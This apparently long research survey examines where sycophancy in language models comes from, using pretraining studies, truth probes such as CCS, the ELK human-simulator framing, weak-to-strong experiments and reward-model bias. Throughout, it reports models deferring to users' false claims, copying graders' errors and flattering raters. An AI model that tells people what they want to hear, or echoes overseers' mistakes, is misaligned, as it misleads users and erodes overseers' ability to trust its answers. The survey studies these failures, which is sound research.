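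Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, disagree with the second half of this conclusion. They tested 741 saved copies of models from 30 lines of development and found that models usually start giving in to users before post-training. Each prompt contains a moral story, such as one about a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and a verdict that the researchers wrote for the assistant. The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and Huang and Cai measure how much more often the verdict changes after the disagreement. A model may abandon a verdict it didn't produce more readily than its own. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B reversed the supplied verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark, which is close to chance.

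Their records also show that "base model" no longer always means a model trained only on human text. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra reversals caused by an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just after the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. Qwen2.5-7B, the only base model in the July study by Gupta and colleagues that followed cues more than its tuned version, was pretrained on text that earlier chat models had filtered and partly written. Apertus v1 8B also had instruction data in its pretraining corpus but yielded little until post-training, so such data isn't always enough to make a base model sycophantic. Even so, a recent base model could have learned sycophancy from assistants' replies rather than from people's.

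Evidence from inside the networks favours the view that tuned models inherit sycophancy from pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how much attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, contribute to agreement with the user. Nine of the ten most influential heads in the later layers were the same in a base model and its tuned version, with almost identical effects. The strongest heads in the early layers had more than twice as much effect after tuning. Post-training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism in this model, as the pretraining explanation predicts.

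### Predicting real people

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tested human habits other than agreeing with a user. They reran classic experiments with simulated participants, each identified by a title and surname such as "Ms. Huang". In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People usually turn down very unequal splits. Of the five models tested, only the largest did the same, while the smaller ones hardly responded to the size of the offer. In a version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 75 of 100 simulated participants gave every electric shock the experimenter ordered, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40.

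Those models were tuned, but Aher and colleagues also ran GPT-3's original base model, davinci, in an experiment on general knowledge. The table gives the median answer to each question, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) in brackets.

| Question and correct answer | People | Base model (davinci) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human: 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
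| Melting point of aluminium in °C: 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in Fahrenheit: 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars: 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air in m/s: 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (0) |

For each question, at least half of GPT-4's simulated participants gave the same answer, and it was nearly always exactly right. Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy and suspect that post-training causes it, though OpenAI hasn't released enough detail about the models to confirm this. The base model's answers are spread out like people's but don't otherwise match them closely. Its median is closer to the human median than GPT-4's is on only two of the five questions.

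Opinion surveys may be easier to simulate than experiments. Aher and colleagues point out that the links between political views and demographic traits are plain in internet text, whereas what people do in an experiment can contradict what they say. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which chat tuning made the model's probabilities for simulated people match the real frequencies of answers considerably less well. They also mention that simulated respondents' average scores on personality questionnaires look normal, but their traits correlate with each other more strongly than real people's do, so each simulated person fits a type too closely.

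Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, reviewed simulations of people in economics, psychology and other fields and concluded that they are not yet reliable. They cite a study in which GPT-4's replies passed as human 51% of the time after three turns of conversation and 13.3% after twenty. Models also tend to be less averse to losses than people and to discount future rewards more heavily. The review is right that researchers shouldn't substitute such simulations for human participants. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because the models named in its main comparison are all versions of GPT-4 that were tuned for chat after pretraining. Some of its comparisons also measure skill more than resemblance to people. For example, GPT-4 earned a 28% return in a trading task where human traders earned 39%, but a perfect simulation of a bad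 trader would have earned less than either.

Kang and colleagues compared seven pairs of base models and their tuned versions. Each model wrote a person's next turn in conversations from Reddit, from logs of people talking to chatbots, or from two collections in which people plan or book something together. One of their measures, MAUVE, rates the overlap between two sets of text from 0 to 1. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and the chatbot logs, and the tuned models scored substantially lower. The tuned models also assigned much higher probability to their own replies than to real people's, while the base models assigned about the same probability to both.

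In one of the planning conversations, the simulated person has a private list of wishes for a day out, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other speaker opens by asking how they are. The real person answered "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." The base model wrote a similar reply. The tuned model wrote that it was good and immediately added a request for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Tuned simulators expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

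The comparison is limited because the tuned models were told to simulate a user, while the base models received only the conversation. The tuned Qwen2.5-14B also matched the order in which people make requests, give information and so on slightly better than its base version did. In long conversations, base models drift off topic and lose track of what a speaker wants. The best simulator overall used a base model to write several candidate replies and a tuned model to choose among them.

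A high MAUVE score means that a thousand simulated replies, taken together, look like a thousand real ones, even if no single reply is what that person would have said. Kang and colleagues use a similar distinction to dispute a claim that language models have passed the Turing test. In the study behind that claim, judges picked a GPT model as the human 70% of the time. Judges who couldn't tell the model from a person would have picked it half the time, so these judges were detecting a difference and mislabeling it. A model can win such a contest by always giving the most typical human reply, which no group of people would do.

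In the dialogue experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, training on real replies improved prediction and training on a judge's scores made it worse. They started from a chat-tuned model because it followed formatting instructions more consistently. Without a base model for comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the ability to predict people comes from pretraining. But in the version that reasoned before replying, most of the improvement came within the first 100 training steps. That would make sense if the tuned model still had most of this ability and needed little training to use it again.

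### How much depends on the prompt

A base model's behaviour changes a great deal with its prompt, sometimes in unexpected ways. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3 was more truthful with a "helpful" prompt than with a "harmful" one, but the share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed, and was only 21% with the helpful prompt. By suggesting a careful author, the helpful prompt seems to have made the answers more guarded without adding correct information. This may be a limitation of GPT-3, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a change of context is enough to bring out a base model's knowledge.

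The prompt matters even more for deference. In their October paper, Gupta and colleagues took questions on which a tuned model had followed a wrong suggestion and gave them to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the suggestion on 22% of them. When they placed eight ordinary user-assistant exchanges before each question, none containing a misleading suggestion, the rate rose to 69%. They then rewrote the exchanges as plain questions and answers, without chat roles, and tried both versions on new questions. On those that the base model could answer either way, it followed the wrong suggestion 46% of the time after the chat version and never after the plain one. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, but a second model showed the same pattern more weakly, at 17% and 0%.

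By default, a base model continues the document it is given. Most documents have human authors, so its output resembles what people write, including their disagreements and some of their errors. It is much less reliable at imitating one particular person, especially someone with less knowledge than the model has. How strongly it sides with the reader depends on whether the text looks like a conversation with an assistant, the format in which developers train and use chat models. Gupta and colleagues found that about 200 generic assistant examples, none with misleading cues, were enough to make the base model follow suggestions in chat format as often as a fully fine-tuned model. A developer could therefore get a deferential assistant before any grader has rewarded deference.

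## Do models hold what people believe apart from what is true?

A base model might compute what people would say about whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis without separately computing whether it does. Later training could then connect only the human answer to the output, unless it built the true answer from scratch. If the model computes both, training can connect whichever is easier to the output. A base model's answers don't show which of these it does, because a model that repeats a myth may or may not also represent that it is a myth. Researchers therefore look at the activations, the numbers that a network passes from one layer to the next as it processes a text.

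### How a linear probe works

At each token and each layer, the activations form a list of numbers, φ, usually thousands of them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·φ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

To build a truth probe, researchers run labelled statements through the model and choose w and b so that p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. This doesn't change the model. They then test the probe on new statements. A simpler method sets w to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one.

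Truth probes often score well, and *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why next-token prediction might lead a model to represent truth. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, a model that tracks whether a text has been accurate so far can better predict the rest. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorized individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true statements from false ones. The same reasoning would apply to anything else that clusters in documents, such as the beliefs of a political party.

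A high score doesn't show that a probe has found truth, because a probe for what people believe would also score high. People wrote the labels, so the training statements are ones like "Paris is in France", where what people believe and what is true are the same. Both reporters in the SmartVault example passed their training in the same way.

Some probes track neither what people believe nor what is true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements without the word "not" and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was about 0, so the probes classified true negations as false and false ones as true. One likely reason is that those layers represent whether words such as "Paris" and "France" go together, whatever the sentence claims about them. The problem disappears in the middle layers, where *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026)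 finds that truth probes are most accurate. But *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes failed on negation and on new collections of medical questions, though they worked well when the style changed.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true and can't both be false. For each yes-no question, it forms a contrast pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both. The most obvious difference between them is the last word, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average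 "No" activation from every "No" text. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training reduces the average of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes any pair in which neither probability is close to zero.

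| p⁺ for "Yes" | p⁻ for "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but it doesn't identify which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored better on the test questions.

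Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on ten sets of questions about film reviews, topics, story endings, common sense and similar matters. The models' direct answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for any bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on the correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. Researchers still dispute whether a model's activations generally contain more information than its answers. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that they mostly don't.

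Burns and colleagues also placed absurd questions and answers before the real question, including one in which telescopes work by "eye beams". The accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's knowledge seems to have stayed intact while its answers got worse. However, most of the other models were barely affected, and examples with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from imitating falsehoods.

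None of the ten sets was designed around questions that most people get wrong, so these results can't separate truth from human opinion. Burns recognized this, and guessed that the language models of the time had features for roughly what a human would say is true and nothing beyond that. He thought future models might also represent their own conclusions, and that CCS could find either kind of feature. He expected only a few features to pass the consistency test, and suggested collecting them all and comparing them on questions too hard for any person. On those questions, the feature for human opinion should give probabilities close to 50/50, while the feature for the model's own conclusions should be confident. This might work on questions that people know they can't answer, but it wouldn't work on common misconceptions, where people are confident and wrong.

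### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the consistency test rules out very little. If g is any property of a question with value 0 or 1, a probe that gives p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g has zero loss, because p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) = g − g = 0 and the smaller of g and 1 − g is also 0. In the SmartVault's notation, g could be the human's answer h(x), the better-informed answer t(x), or whether the question contains the letter k. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could express all of these properties or that training would find them, so the researchers ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters.

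In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues ended each film-review prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and in many runs it separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. CCS learned Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. The researchers note that CCS might only detect whether the word given as her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, so the result needn't mean that the network represents what Alice believes.

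That explanation doesn't work for a version in which Alice's opinion is implicit. The prompt shows her sorting texts by topic. She is always right except when a text is about a company, which she deliberately mislabels because she dislikes capitalism. She gives no opinion on the final text. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, and almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while being accurate on everything else. Simpler methods, such as taking the direction in which the activations vary most, usually gave the right answer. So both answers were available in the same activations. But Alice's answer is also the most likely continuation of that prompt, so a probe that predicts the next word would give the same results as one that detects her opinion.

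Farquhar and colleagues also looked for a case in which CCS clearly found the mistaken beliefs of people with a certain political stance, but they mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They still thought it very likely that features representing such beliefs exist. Burns expected a handful of truth-like features, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because tracking the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

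One reader of the paper argued that a base model contains only human simulators, so it has no knowledge of its own to find. The closest thing, in the reader's view, would be an average human opinion, computed about halfway through the network, which later layers adjust to whoever is speaking. A coauthor replied that a model might simulate far more than real people, including fictional beings, artificial systems that people interact with, or an entity it puts together from concepts it learned separately. The reader agreed, and had meant "human simulators" to cover any text-producing process that involves people, such as a Wikipedia community repeatedly editing a page. The coauthor agreed that the lack of models trained to act as agents significantly limited the experiments. The reader's claim still seems too strong, because pretraining text contains measurements and program outputs as well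 as opinions.

Newer methods have had mixed results. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained models without human labels that did about as well as models trained with them, including on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. This is encouraging, since a method that only recovered popular opinion should do badly there. But in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that most such methods pick up the most prominent feature, even when the prompt clearly asks for a different one. On a set of political claims, the methods tracked political leaning better than accuracy. In one technique, a model repeatedly labels questions, using its previous labels as examples. On questions of political values, it ended up marking every liberal answer as correct, which confuses one group's beliefs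 with the truth.

### Bob's mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on 12 sets of questions in which the true answer and a person's answer differ by design. The models learn to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to follow a wrong rule when it contains "Bob". For example, Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero, so he puts Sydney there but not New York. In arithmetic, he accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 35 = 57.

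The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. The two differ on Bob's questions, where probes in the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, while some probes in later layers followed the model's output. This fits the suggestion that a network first works out an answer and then adapts it to the speaker.

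Mallen and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probe was trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. It scored 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which is about 75% of the gap. CCS recovered 54% in the same test, but only 15% when it was trained on all the questions without labels, as it was designed to be. On one model, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero when the researchers varied the wording of the questions.

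Probes trained on Bob's answers didn't switch to Alice's when the name changed either, which suggests that Bob's rule could still be read from the network. A network can therefore hold a person's mistaken answer and the correct one at the same time. But fine-tuning taught these models both answers directly, and Bob's mistakes follow simple rules, unlike most human misconceptions. So the experiment doesn't show that pretraining on ordinary text gives a model both.

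### What a character believes and what is true

Stories provide a more natural test. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses one in which a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't and still believes the pitcher contains oat milk. The researchers gave these stories to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, and trained separate probes on each attention head for what was in the pitcher and what Noor believed. Probes on many heads could identify what was in the pitcher, but on most heads the probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance. On a group of heads in the middle layers, probes identified her belief with over 80% accuracy.

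The model's answers showed the same imbalance. When asked what a character believed, it was right 95% of the time if the character had seen the change and 33% if they hadn't, because it tended to give the real situation. Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the pattern for "the character believes this, but it is false". This raised accuracy on mistaken characters to 66% and lowered it to 85% on the others. Pushing the activations in a random direction had almost no effect, so the network uses something close to what the probes found.

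The truth was easier for this model to get right than a person's belief. We would expect the opposite if simulating humans were always easier. But these stories state the truth outright, and the imbalance may be a weakness of small models, since GPT-4 was right about mistaken characters 98% of the time.

General knowledge is closer to what a grader would ask about. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They tested it on false statements that people of the time believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They scaled their truth probe so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. After training on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the average score of the period's false beliefs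 rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. The model also defended these beliefs only 14% of the time when challenged. Playing someone with false beliefs seems to change a model's output much more than it changes whatever the probe measures.

In these figures, the score is also about 0.38 before any role-play, well above that of ordinary falsehoods. The probe may partly track how many people have believed a statement or how plausible it sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that it could reflect how likely a statement is to appear in text. If so, the feature researchers call truth partly reflects human opinion.

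Other kinds of training changed the probe's scores more. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful examples makes it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. This fine-tuning raised the scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in a wider set when challenged. Later training can therefore alter a model's internal representation of truth as well as its answers, and training on human judgments might do so too.

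Conversation can also shift a probe's reading. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truth probe to a model's first answer, froze it, and applied it again after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that truth probes may capture the model's own, possibly wrong, judgment as it answers, and finds that this signal predicts whether the model will retract the answer. Such a signal could help catch a model that says what it doesn't believe, but it couldn't correct a model that had adopted the human error as its own judgment.

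### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations without showing that the model's output depends on it. With enough training data, a probe may even learn to work out the answer itself from simpler information in the activations. Mallen and colleagues found that the directions given by the difference in means influenced their models' output far more than those found by logistic regression, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate, recovering almost the same share of the gap. Testing whether the output depends on the information requires changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes, as Zhu and colleagues did with Noor's beliefs.

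Success on questions with known answers also doesn't show that a probe would work where no person knows the answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discards every question on which the model's usual answer disagrees with the accepted one, to keep only knowledge the model demonstrably has. This is sensible for detecting lies, but it removes any case in which the model might be right and the accepted answer wrong. Even the hard questions in the Bob experiments had known answers.

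Burns and colleagues point out that the model must also actively evaluate whether the statement in front of it is true. A network might predict the results of a chemistry experiment better than any chemist without connecting that ability to the sentence "this reaction is safe". The probe could then find only the chemists' opinion. If the probe did disagree with every chemist, nobody could tell from the probe alone whether it had found better knowledge or a mistake.

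## What does training on human judgments select in such a model?

Several computations inside a model could produce the labels its graders want, and training strengthens some of them more than others. Which ones it strengthens most depends partly on how easily training can reach each computation from the base model (the pretraining prior) and partly on how well each computation predicts the labels (the fit).

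### Twenty wrong labels

Bayes' rule gives an idealized version of this. If S is the human simulator and T the direct translator, then

log₂ [P(S | labels) / P(T | labels)] = log₂ [P(S) / P(T)] + Σ log₂ [P(label | S) / P(label | T)].

The first term on the right is the prior, and the sum is the fit. Both are measured in bits, so each additional bit doubles the odds.

Suppose people label 2,000 yes-or-no answers and get 20 of them wrong because of common misconceptions. The simulator and the translator make the same predictions for the 1,980 correct labels, so these add nothing to the sum. On each of the 20 errors, the simulator gives the recorded label a probability of 95% and the translator gives it 5%, so each error favours the simulator by log₂ 19, or about 4.25 bits. Together the errors favour it by about 85 bits, or odds of roughly 4 × 10²⁵ to one. Although 99% of the labels are correct,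 the translator remains more probable only if the prior favoured it by more than 85 bits. If there were no errors, the sum would be zero and the odds would stay where the prior set them.

Training favours the simulator only if the graders' errors are predictable. If the 20 wrong labels were random slips, knowing about people wouldn't help to predict them, and they would favour neither computation. A model could memorize them, but specifying which 20 of the 2,000 labels are wrong takes about 158 bits, more than the 85 it would gain. The simulator also has to predict these particular graders, because it loses 4.25 bits whenever it predicts a mistake they didn't make, and 20 such false alarms would cancel its advantage.

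Developers often look for bad labels by checking whether raters agree. This catches slips but can miss shared misconceptions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which a check for agreement doesn't remove.

Real training changes a network in small steps and doesn't choose between two finished hypotheses, so the 85 bits are only a guide. But the same two terms appear in the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, a reward model learns to predict which of two replies people prefer, and the language model then learns to score highly without moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, begin from the known solution to this problem,

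π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp[β r(x, y)],

where π_base(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β sets how hard training pushes towards high reward. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and βr is higher by 1 for agreeing. The odds of agreement, 3 to 7, are then multiplied by e, which raises the probability to about 54%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward would raise this to just 2.7%. A biased reward therefore does the most damage where the starting model was undecided.

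### Simplicity and speed

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge", the report that introduced the SmartVault, discusses reasons why training might prefer the translator even if no label separated it from the simulator. One is that the translator might be simpler. A simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, while a translator only needs to find each human concept in the predictor's computation. Many training methods favour simpler solutions, so they might favour the translator.

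The translator becomes more complex as the predictor does. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, the diamond is easy to find. If it represents the world as molecules, atoms or fields, each further level of description makes the translation longer, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. For a large enough predictor, simulating a person is therefore simpler than translating.

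They also considered penalising computation. This might favour the translator, because a simulator has to work through a person's reasoning to answer even one question, while a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. They thought this more promising than penalising complexity, but it could fail if the training questions require only easy human inferences. Simulation then takes a fixed amount of computation, and translation can require more than that as the predictor grows.

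A variation penalizes the reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, which later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether people will see the rip. The penalty fails if a more careful robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody could find out. The predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out whether he takes the diamond.

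These arguments are weaker for a language model, because later training only has to connect an existing model of human reasoning to the answer. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes a million bits to specify. At 4.25 bits per error, simulation would be worthwhile for a reporter starting from nothing only after about 235,000 systematic errors. If the model of human reasoning already exists, and connecting it to the output takes 50 bits more than connecting the better-informed answer, 12 errors are enough. The translator's speed advantage also shrinks, because a language model already does much of the computation needed for simulation when it predicts text.

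These figures are invented, and the second could just as well favour the translator. In the experiments with Bob's mistakes, probes could read the correct answer from the middle layers even when the model was about to give Bob's, so a translator might not have to be learned from scratch either. Pretraining makes simulation much easier to learn, but the simulator is easier overall only if the better-informed answer is harder to connect to the output.

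### A strong student and a weak supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* measured how far a model copies its grader's mistakes when it could do better. The researchers wanted to know what would happen when people supervise models that know more than they do, so they had a small model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct labels and then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They trained the large base model, the student, on these labels, and trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to set a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the supervisor's performance and this ceiling that the student closes.

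A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

| Task | Typical PGR | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on ethics, common sense, sentiment and so on | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
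| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Stays low |

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, which a pure simulator of the supervisor could not do. But the results were worst for predicting people's preferences, the task developers use to train reward models.

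The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10%.

Copying increased during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points for preferences and 15 for the language questions, but finding the peak requires the correct labels. This pattern is expected if the prior favoured the correct answer and evidence for copying the supervisor's errors accumulated during training. In the example with 2,000 labels, a translator with a prior advantage of 30 bits would lose that advantage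 at the eighth error, after about 800 labels.

The researchers also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, including those that contradict the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language questions rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But the added term helped little or did harm on some tasks, especially when the two models were close in size.

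Larger student models repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn those errors. If the same were true of human errors, the worry about human simulators would become less serious as models improved.

### Errors that are easy to copy

The same paper gives a good reason not to draw that conclusion. Its students had learned to predict human text and had no comparable practice at predicting small models, so they had to learn the supervisor's odd pattern of errors from a limited number of labels. They had also probably met many of the correct answers, or something close to them, in pretraining. For both reasons, the prior favoured the correct answer. Neither reason applies when human graders judge answers to questions that no person can answer, because the model has had a great deal of practice at predicting people and hasn't read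 the correct answers anywhere.

An image experiment tested whether students still do well when pretraining hasn't shown them the answers. The students had learned from pictures without labels, and their supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The larger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering about 42% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling (the PGR). So a student can surpass its supervisor using knowledge it never saw as answers. However, pretraining had also given this student no practice at predicting AlexNet.

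To study errors that are easy to copy, the researchers took a model's activations on science questions and trained each supervisor on only some of the features. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly, and it barely improved on its supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, with the same overall error rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the labels of an easily copied supervisor, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's own accuracy. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as expected from the example with the 20 errors.

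In the most extreme test, every prompt ended with a sentence giving the supervisor's answer as somebody's opinion. Average PGR fell from about 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%. With the added reward for confidence, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%. This shows how badly training can go when imitation is this easy, but it exaggerates the danger from human graders, because the student could copy the answer from the prompt, whereas a human simulator must work out what the grader would think.

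Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) later tested part of the explanation in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeating the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks. Before training, they measured how similar the two models' mistakes were, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The more similar the mistakes, the less the student gained from training (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy).

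Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but the strong model got right after training on correct labels. Students answered 71.9% of these correctly, so they repeated the supervisor's mistake on at most 28.1%. On questions that the supervisor got right but the strong model still got wrong after that training, students were correct 42.2% of the time. Some of their improvement therefore came from the supervisor's knowledge rather than their own.

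If models trained on human text make mistakes like those of their human graders, the correlation suggests they will gain less from human labels. But two models can also make the same mistakes because neither knows the answer, and the experiment doesn't distinguish this from one model simulating the other.

According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), theoretical work has found that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes three earlier explanations for the filtering: the student may have more capacity than its supervisor, it may train under stronger penalties on complexity, or its training may stop before it learns the errors. None of these would protect much against human errors that a student already represents well and can learn from a few examples. A test with students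 pretrained on their supervisor's own text is still missing.

### What people reward

The most studied systematic error in human grading is a preference for agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants trained on human feedback, then examined whether human preference data could be a cause. They used 23 features of each pair of replies to predict which reply people had chosen. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. With truthfulness and the other features held constant, people were more likely to choose the reply that matched the user's beliefs.

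Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. A rater may like a supportive reply while knowing it is wrong, or may share the user's misconception and think the reply is right. If raters share the misconception, the human answer scores higher than the correct one, as in the example with the 20 errors. If they like the support but know the reply is wrong, the labels favour a model that predicts approval, and what the raters believe matters less. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because they are judging their own belief.

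They also checked whether reward models have learned the bias. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken view, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. They then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others.

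A large study from Meta suggests that raters have a weaker preference for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, argue that agreement is sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction. They used a language model to judge how valid each claim was and how far each reply agreed with it. The model matched the majority verdict of human labellers 92% of the time on a test set. They then took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one.

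| Set of preferences | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters acting as users) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In all three sets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The differences between the sets seriously weaken the simple claim that people reward flattery. Raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred replies that didn't endorse an invalid moral claim, while Chatbot Arena's users clearly preferred those that did. The preferences in the data can therefore depend on who rates the replies and what they are asked to do.

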